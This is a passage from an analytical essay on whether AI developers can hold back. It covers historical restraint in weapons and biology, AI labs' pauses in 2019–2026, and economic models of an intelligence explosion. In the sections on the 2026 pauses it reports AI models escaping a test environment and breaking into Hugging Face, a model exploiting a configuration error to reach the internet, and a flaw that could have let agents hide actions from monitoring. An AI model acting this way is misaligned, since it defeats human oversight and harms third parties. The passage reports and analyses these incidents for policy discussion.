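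Maas thinks the selection problem works the other way. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, while weapons that nobody built get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. He has a point, but several entries on his own list are doubtful. The flying shuttle took thousands of years to reach weavers because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone held it back. He also includes Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications, but the United States carried it out in 1963 and gave up the idea later because satellites worked better.

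His best examples are more specific. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. In both cases, though, the governments already had more destructive power than they could use.

### What AI has in common with these cases

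Restraint is less likely with AI than with most of these technologies because companies can earn money from it at every stage. Maas observes that restraint has been easier when a project needed a long and uncertain effort with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public was disgusted by it. An AI model that falls well short of human ability can have millions of paying customers, whereas a half-finished nuclear weapon is worthless to a country. AI Impacts expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear power plants could.

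AI also has obvious military uses, so Dafoe's mechanism applies to it much more strongly than to cloning. Biological weapons had military uses too, but a country with nuclear weapons could do without them. It is harder to think of a military substitute for AI, which can help with intelligence, planning, cyberattacks and the control of other weapons.

It is also unclear what exactly a ban on AI would forbid. The biologists at Asilomar could list experiments, and everyone can tell whether a country has tested a bomb or a cloned child has been born. AI improves gradually, and no single new model is obviously the one that nobody should build. Even a willing government would have trouble telling forbidden projects from permitted ones because, as AI Impacts notes, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Some people want to cap the computation that may go into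 any one model. A cap would be clear but somewhat arbitrary, and developers would have an incentive to get more out of the computation they were allowed.

The main reason to think restraint could work is that few groups could build superintelligence. Borretti argues that it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and asks how something so centralised could be inevitable. He counts only two frontier companies, both in the same city, and only two countries in the race. His count of companies is too low, since Google and others also train models at or near the frontier, but he is right that far fewer groups could build such a system than could edit an embryo. Most of the potential builders also depend on the same few makers of advanced chips. He adds that nuclear proliferation must once have looked much harder to stop than AI does now, because even a country as poor as North Korea could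 build nuclear weapons.

If such a system became cheap enough to build, AI would be more like germline editing, where one determined scientist was enough, than like nuclear weapons, which need large and visible factories.

### Two readings of the record

A pessimist can point out that nearly everyone who held back lost little by it. The biologists expected to resume their work, and hardly anyone wanted a cloned child. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept its nuclear ones. The atomic bomb did look decisive, and the United States built it within seven years of the discovery of fission. Other countries followed. Agreements without inspections failed badly, and the worst violator, the Soviet Union, had helped write the treaty it broke.

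An optimist can answer that if the pessimist's theory were right, dozens of countries would have nuclear weapons by now, and the first germline-edited babies would have set off a rush to make more. Maas argues that the record of restraint is far from perfect but better than states' interests alone would suggest, and often better than people expected at the time. Many of the delays also lasted decades, and a similar delay in AI would allow time for a great deal of safety research.

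People have often delayed or given up things they could build, so nobody can infer that superhuman AI will arrive in the next ten or twenty years just because it is possible. But history has no clear case in which every capable state permanently gave up something that each thought would be both profitable and decisive in war.

The closest precedent is probably the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against ballistic missiles. Each worried that such defences would let the other attack without fear of retaliation. American satellites spotted a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and six years later the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew so that it could build defences. However, missile defences worked badly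 for most of that time, so the two countries gave up much less than they would by agreeing not to build superhuman AI.

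## Have AI developers held back when their rivals might not?

AI companies have held back models or paused training several times since 2019, often alone. We can look at why they did so and whether their rivals took advantage, as Vinge would have expected.

### GPT-2 and the six-month letter

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. This language model could continue a passage of text much more fluently than earlier ones. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

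No incident had forced OpenAI to delay the release, and it lost little by waiting because it had no products to sell. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had expected other researchers to replicate the model and had hoped only to gain some time. It also continued its research during the delay, and in 2020 it followed with GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large.

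In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause. One signatory, Elon Musk, launched the AI company xAI less than four months later. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, according to Inc. Russia.

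Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has since given a better reason for ignoring it. He doubts that developers could have made good use of the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thinks studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The letter called for a pause that included all the key developers and that outsiders could verify, at a time when nobody had a way to verify one. Because it didn't call on any developer to stop alone, its failure is weak evidence about whether one would. The failure does show that public pressure, without an incident or a law behind it, was not enough to bring about a pause.

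### A promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing alone if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

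This is Vinge's argument as company policy. It also resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic had never announced a training pause under the old pledge, so it withdrew the pledge before it had visibly held the company back. Of all the cases here, this one supports Vinge's argument most clearly, because the pledge was open-ended and Anthropic loosened it with its competitors in mind.

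### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 several OpenAI models used a chain of software flaws and stolen credentials to escape from an isolated test environment, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused the training of one of the models involved. Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter, said afterwards that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare. According to Inc. Russia, he thought the main difficulty was slowing down without shutting out smaller competitors or making it look as if the leading companies were colluding.

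In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published late that month, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms for slowing frontier AI if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, but neither gave anything up by doing so, because it didn't require anyone to slow down.

Some people doubted the companies' motives. Inc. Russia, drawing on TechCrunch, points out that large developers may profit from making their systems sound dangerous. An OpenAI executive, Dean Ball, had said that freely downloadable models such as the Chinese Kimi K3 could undermine the leading laboratories' business, and a general slowdown might protect them from such rivals. Altman himself thought that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for keeping AI in few hands. This suspicion applies to calls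 for everyone to slow down, but it less easily explains why a company would stop its own training while its rivals continue.

OpenAI did that in August. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, the company pointed to two developments. One was the Hugging Face incident, and the other was early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be "Critical", the highest level of danger in OpenAI's own safety framework, for cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes.)

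OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the company claimed the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If that was right, the August pause hadn't caused OpenAI to fall behind.

The following week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with several other laboratories, but that some might not agree, Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry agreed on shared safety standards.

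### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again within weeks. A model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause also covered internal use of those models, so its researchers presumably had to work without their best tools.

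OpenAI used the pause to have AI agents try to break out of its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

OpenAI kept one restriction after training resumed. It now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. The restriction may matter more than the 11-day pause, because it has no end date and could make it harder to train models for tasks that involve the web.

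It remained unclear after the pause whether OpenAI's systems were secure. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

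In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation or how it told users what it had done. These are safety problems, but they are also product faults. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files wants it to do only what it was told, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have made the same decision.

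The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with less output. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percent on one test of agents at less than a third of the cost. It was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded to the model's ratings with more monitoring and stricter filters. So the company had given up one release, but within two months it was selling a system that was more capable in an area that worries people more than most.

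### Amodei proposes a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, about a week before OpenAI's 11-day pause began. He had become convinced that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities. He calls this pacing and distinguishes it from halting training or technical progress. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

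His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

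Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step doesn't slow a company down by itself, but a rival can't trust a promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

Altman replied within days in a statement reported by The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said that pacing did not mean stopping, that it had real downsides, and that competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness. He thought companies could begin without a new law or an exemption from competition law. He added that OpenAI already wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before large reinforcement learning runs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

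OpenAI, a rival, copied Anthropic's step by making the same commitment on evaluators. It is less clear how fully either company has kept its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but says it has not been fully met in practice. In his account, the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

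Amodei calls his theory of why rivals copy one another's good behaviour the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If so, a developer benefits from being careful even when its rivals are not, which is one of the conditions that Askell and colleagues thought would make cooperation more likely.

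Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, because a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that this means Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and giving others a reason to race. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one, so the strategy doesn't require Anthropic to lead.

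### Six weeks in November

On 30 November, when he published the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. No incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety and security were still not good enough in January. Anthropic had moved staff to security work, and they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

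Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, recently paused the general release of new ones, and adopted a short waiting period before new models may be used to help build their successors.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic lost by doing all this. The company had gone public earlier in the month, and its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't panic. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

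The six-week delay may also achieve less than its length suggests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the group's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. Anthropic is postponing a training run but not the research that goes into it, so a run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers have learned by then. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and such models depend on many uncertain assumptions, but the delay to AI is clearly shorter than six weeks.

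### Is a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable"?

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

Only the first of these reasons concerns rivals, and it applies to a pause that China doesn't join. The other two are reasons not to want a pause even if everyone joined. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it couldn't be.

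None of the three reasons shows that a single company could not stop. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about safety implies that it could. He seems to think that getting everyone else to stop is infeasible.

The AI Futures Project proposes almost the opposite policy. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American developers should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and that even then they should go as slowly as they can without losing.

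The two sides disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. A leading country could perhaps delay briefly and still stay ahead, but any American lead over China is too short for the delay Lifland has in mind, so he thinks an agreement is probably necessary. Both accept part of Vinge's reasoning, since neither would hold back indefinitely while a determined rival caught up.

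### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They value commercial competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

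They propose that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They also propose requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing a capability threshold.

To measure capability they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who first suggested the measure, admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from the company's internal code.

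Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. They argue that without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down cannot know whether the others are doing the same. Their account fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, because they present OpenAI as willing to hold back if it could be sure its rivals would too.

However, the proposal does little to provide that assurance. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Amodei wants the law to settle these questions, while OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies. Until a limit exists, the commitment doesn't require OpenAI to give anything up.

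### The developers that kept going

OpenAI's main rivals did not stop when it did. Anthropic launched its Claude Opus 5.5 model on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Google limited access to Argon at first but announced no comparable pause in training.

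These launches show that one company's pause was not enough to make the others pause, even though they had all just seen what happened to Hugging Face. They don't show that rivals took advantage of OpenAI's pause. Developers prepare a frontier model for months, so both companies must have been planning their releases well before OpenAI stopped.

The US government gave AI developers little encouragement to hold back. President Trump promised on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On the same day, the leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump's opposition therefore doesn't prevent a company from slowing itself down. It matters more for the second step of Amodei's plan, which needs government support.

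Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, is another opponent. He said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that developers make it safe by working in the open. He may well be right about openness, but Nvidia also sells most of the chips that frontier developers use, and they would need fewer if they slowed down.

### Short, cheap or forced

AI developers have sometimes held back alone. OpenAI suspended training in August and again in September without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic postponed a training run it could have started. Neither seems to have fallen out of the leading group because of this. Vinge also wrote about governments in deadly fear, and here a frightening incident that did limited damage was enough to make a company stop for days or weeks. A worse incident might lead to a longer pause.

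But nearly everything in the record also fits a less flattering theory, that companies hold back only when doing so is brief, costs them little or is forced on them. OpenAI's training pauses followed security incidents and ended within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly, but it had no income from the model to lose. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra spared customers a faulty product. Anthropic's November delay is the best counterexample, because no incident forced it. But it was short, and if the AI Futures Project is roughly right, it will barely affect when dangerous systems arrive. The only open-ended promise to stop was Anthropic's, and the company later loosened it.

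The pauses were also too short to test the second half of Vinge's claim, that someone else would build smarter systems first. Even DeepSeek, which responded quickly to OpenAI's first reasoning model, took longer to do so than any of these pauses lasted. A company that stops for 11 days, or even two months, can expect its rivals to have made little progress in that time. We would learn more from a developer that stopped for a year.

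Relying on incidents to slow developers down is also risky because it works only if the early incidents are small enough to survive and alarming enough to change what companies do. The Hugging Face incident was both, but nobody chose its size, and Amodei expects the next swarm to be more capable.

Anthropic's own deadline in January will be a modest test of the theory that restraint must be short. If the company decides its security is inadequate and waits several more months while OpenAI and Google continue training, the theory will look weaker. If it starts on time, we won't learn much, since the safeguards may really be ready.

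## Can AI that improves AI keep speeding up its own progress?

A six-week delay or a lead of a few months could matter very little or a great deal, depending on how much AI speeds up its own development. In economists' models of the process that Good described, an intelligence explosion follows only if certain numbers are large enough, and nobody has measured those numbers well.

The feedback loop starts when a developer uses its best model for AI research, which includes writing code, running experiments and looking for better training methods. This research makes AI software more efficient, so a given ability takes less compute to train and run. The developer can then use the same chips to run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which should find the next improvement sooner.

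But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so the next one may take more work. Progress speeds up only if AI systems get better at research faster than the problems get harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

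### A minimal model

Let S be the efficiency of AI software and I the total research effort spent on it so far. Suppose S = I^r, where r, called the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles when I doubles once. Suppose also that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling S then doubles the number of AI researchers, so I grows at a rate proportional to S.

For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

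| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4, 8, 16 and 32 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 4, 4, 4 and 4 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 4, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.4 months |

If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, though doubling every four months would still make software eight times as efficient each year. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

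Improvements get harder to find in all three rows, including the explosive one. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation of ever-faster doublings instead assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which corresponds to an infinitely large r.

In the model, r also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose a rival starts the same process four months after the leader, and neither copies the other. By then, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's. Eight months later, it is still twice as efficient if r is 1, nearly 12 times as efficient if r is 2, and only a third more efficient if r is 0.5.

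### Why software would not reach infinity

At r = 2, the infinitely many doubling times add up to less than 14 months. If this held literally, software would become infinitely efficient during the second year. But the twentieth doubling would have to take about four hours, and training a frontier model takes weeks or months. Efficiency must also have a ceiling, because a fixed set of chips can perform only a limited number of operations per second and every task requires some operations.

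In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how long each trip around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In the minimal model, this time is zero because every improvement immediately helps with the next one. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, though it can still be faster than exponential. For example, if successive generations each took three months and improved software by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, progress would be extraordinary, but software would never become infinitely efficient.

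The size of the explosion depends on how many doublings are left before software reaches its ceiling. At r = 2, ten doublings would take a little over 13 months and make software about a thousand times as efficient. If only three were left, the explosion would end after about nine months with an eightfold gain. Some parts of the software have little room to improve, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve only by a factor of two. But software as a whole has improved greatly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms reduced the cost of matching GPT-2's ability to predict text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

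### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling sharply everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Achieving that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

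An article in the magazine Asterisk dates the eighteenfold increase in research effort to the years from 1971 to 2014, when chip density doubled about every two years. Effort therefore doubled about every ten years, and density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. That is an r of roughly 5, far above the dividing line, so these figures support the possibility of an intelligence explosion, though people often cite them as evidence against one. Chip progress caused no explosion because people were doing the research, and denser chips did not produce more people.

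The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas applied a similar argument to AI in a November 2026 post for the newsletter Silicon Continent. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), they find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

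The rising cost alone doesn't rule out AI progress that keeps speeding up, because in the minimal model the cost rises even at r = 2. Garicano and Imas's argument is strong only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Smith thinks the debate depends on this comparison, and that we will have to wait to find out which is faster.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, estimate r from past growth rates. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, r is roughly that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, meaning that a given level of ability needs a third as much compute as it did the year before. They assume that research effort also triples each year, since the staff of frontier developers has grown two- to threefold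 a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This gives an r of 1, which is the dividing line.

They also list other estimates of software progress, which would give very different answers.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining of frontier models) | 0.8 |
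| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

The estimates range from a process that slows down quickly to one that explodes, partly because they measure different things. The last two rows may be the most relevant, since an intelligence explosion could use improvements at every stage. But their values of r differ by a factor of nearly two, and developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

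Research effort is just as uncertain. If it had only doubled each year, a threefold improvement in software would imply an r of 1.6. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and software progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower than it appears.

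An r estimated from human research may not apply to AI researchers either. People working in parallel duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call stepping on toes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of automated research, where doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Past estimates of r already allow for duplication among people, but thousands of copies of the same model may be more likely than people to produce the same ideas.

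The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam found some support for this worry in experiments with groups of AI agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he reports that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but soon stops helping much with harder ones. He admits that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

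### Experiments need compute

An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to test it, often by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that never directly shaped a public model. If experiments are the slow part, adding researchers may only lengthen the wait for chips.

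How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In this made-up example, thinking and experiments start out equally important, then AI makes thinking 100 times as plentiful while the compute for experiments stays the same.

| σ | Research output afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 30 times as much |
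| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2 times as much |
| 0 (no substitution at all) | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how frontier developers responded to changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. If a developer shifts heavily towards compute when it gets relatively cheaper, then one can probably stand in for the other. In their baseline version, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In the other version, which allows for the growing amount of compute that experiments on frontier models require, the estimate of σ is about 0, so gains in thinking alone may not be enough to cause one.

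The same data therefore support both answers. The right one depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine. They also had to estimate wages and research compute from limited information. In a later paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, both describe their findings on this question as inconclusive.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments are not enough. The first two rows of the table of r estimates come from a study that found slower software progress in small models than in large ones, so a test on a small model could miss a method that works well at full size. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which, once training compute becomes the limit, even a huge improvement in algorithms adds nothing to a model's capability until the developer gets more chips. But they also suggest that progress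 in small models may have been slower only because developers expected to have more compute each year and so had little reason to look for methods that work well without it.

More efficient software can also relieve the shortage, because experiments on a model of a given ability then need less computing power. A better researcher might also need fewer experiments by choosing more informative ones. Neither effect helps much if ideas can be tested only in training runs at the largest scale, because a fixed amount of hardware can complete only a limited number of those runs.

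Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, though they admit this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Hardware doesn't have to stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that automated research can overcome diminishing returns in two ways. Advances in one field can speed up research in others, and the extra output can pay for more research. A developer whose models earn more can buy more chips and train better models. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it would be slower because chip factories, data centres and power stations take time to build.

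Data could run short as well. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Developers may be able to make the gains from filtering only once. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning look easier to expand, since AI can help design them.

### The work that AI cannot do yet

In the minimal model, AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, they can become the bottleneck. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the steps in a research project and finishes them instantly, while people need as long as before for the other 10 percent. The project then goes ten times as fast, and making the AI better doesn't speed it up any further.

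New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains the general result from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Fully automating invention makes growth accelerate rapidly. If the automation is incomplete and the remaining human tasks are important enough, growth is steady.

The objection that human work limits the speed of AI research is weaker if the human share of that work can shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better AI technology: each chip does more AI research, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. If the human share of the project fell from 10 percent to 5, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. Progress could then keep accelerating for a long time before automation was complete, as long as each new model took over enough of the remaining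 human tasks.

### Does more intelligence produce more intelligence?

Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is the assumption that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows another gain of at least 10 percent, so the gains do not dwindle. He thought the later gains would, if anything, be larger. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

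The example shows one large step, not a series. Turing also worked with many others, and he is one of the most successful designers in history. Thorstad objects that such evidence could at best support a short period of rapid growth, whereas the singularity hypothesis needs growth to continue for a long time. He expects ideas to get harder to find and research to run into bottlenecks. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement at tasks such as chess.

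Thorstad is right that Chalmers's thesis needs much better evidence. His point about linear improvement is less damaging because it depends on the scale used to measure capability. On a common index of AI capability, doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, so exponential growth in compute also produces linear gains. But if every extra point made AI research a fixed percentage faster, those linear gains would make research speed grow exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the whole feedback loop is the same whichever capability scale is used.

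Another doubt is whether AI is improving at the right things. The economist Robin Hanson thinks a system can be superhuman in a few subjects without being able to learn the others easily. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), he points out that AI has recently improved most in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and has made little difference to most other jobs.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, replies that AI research is a subject with checkable answers. He expects AI to become good at it as suddenly as it became good at mathematics. He estimates that once AI matches the best human researchers, each automated researcher will do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it will work ten times as fast and around the clock. He is probably right that much of the work is easy to check. But the factor of 50 applies to thinking and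 typing, and a training run takes just as long however fast the researcher works.

Even good results on checkable research might not last. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, the easiest improvements. Progress could then come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and making that process even cheaper would save almost nothing.

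A narrow acceleration could also continue without spreading to the rest of the economy, if the skills that improve algorithms differ from those most jobs require. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. But they allow that an AI optimising for narrow tests might discover something of general use, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

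### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply r by how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and by how much more capable models become when software gets more efficient. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.
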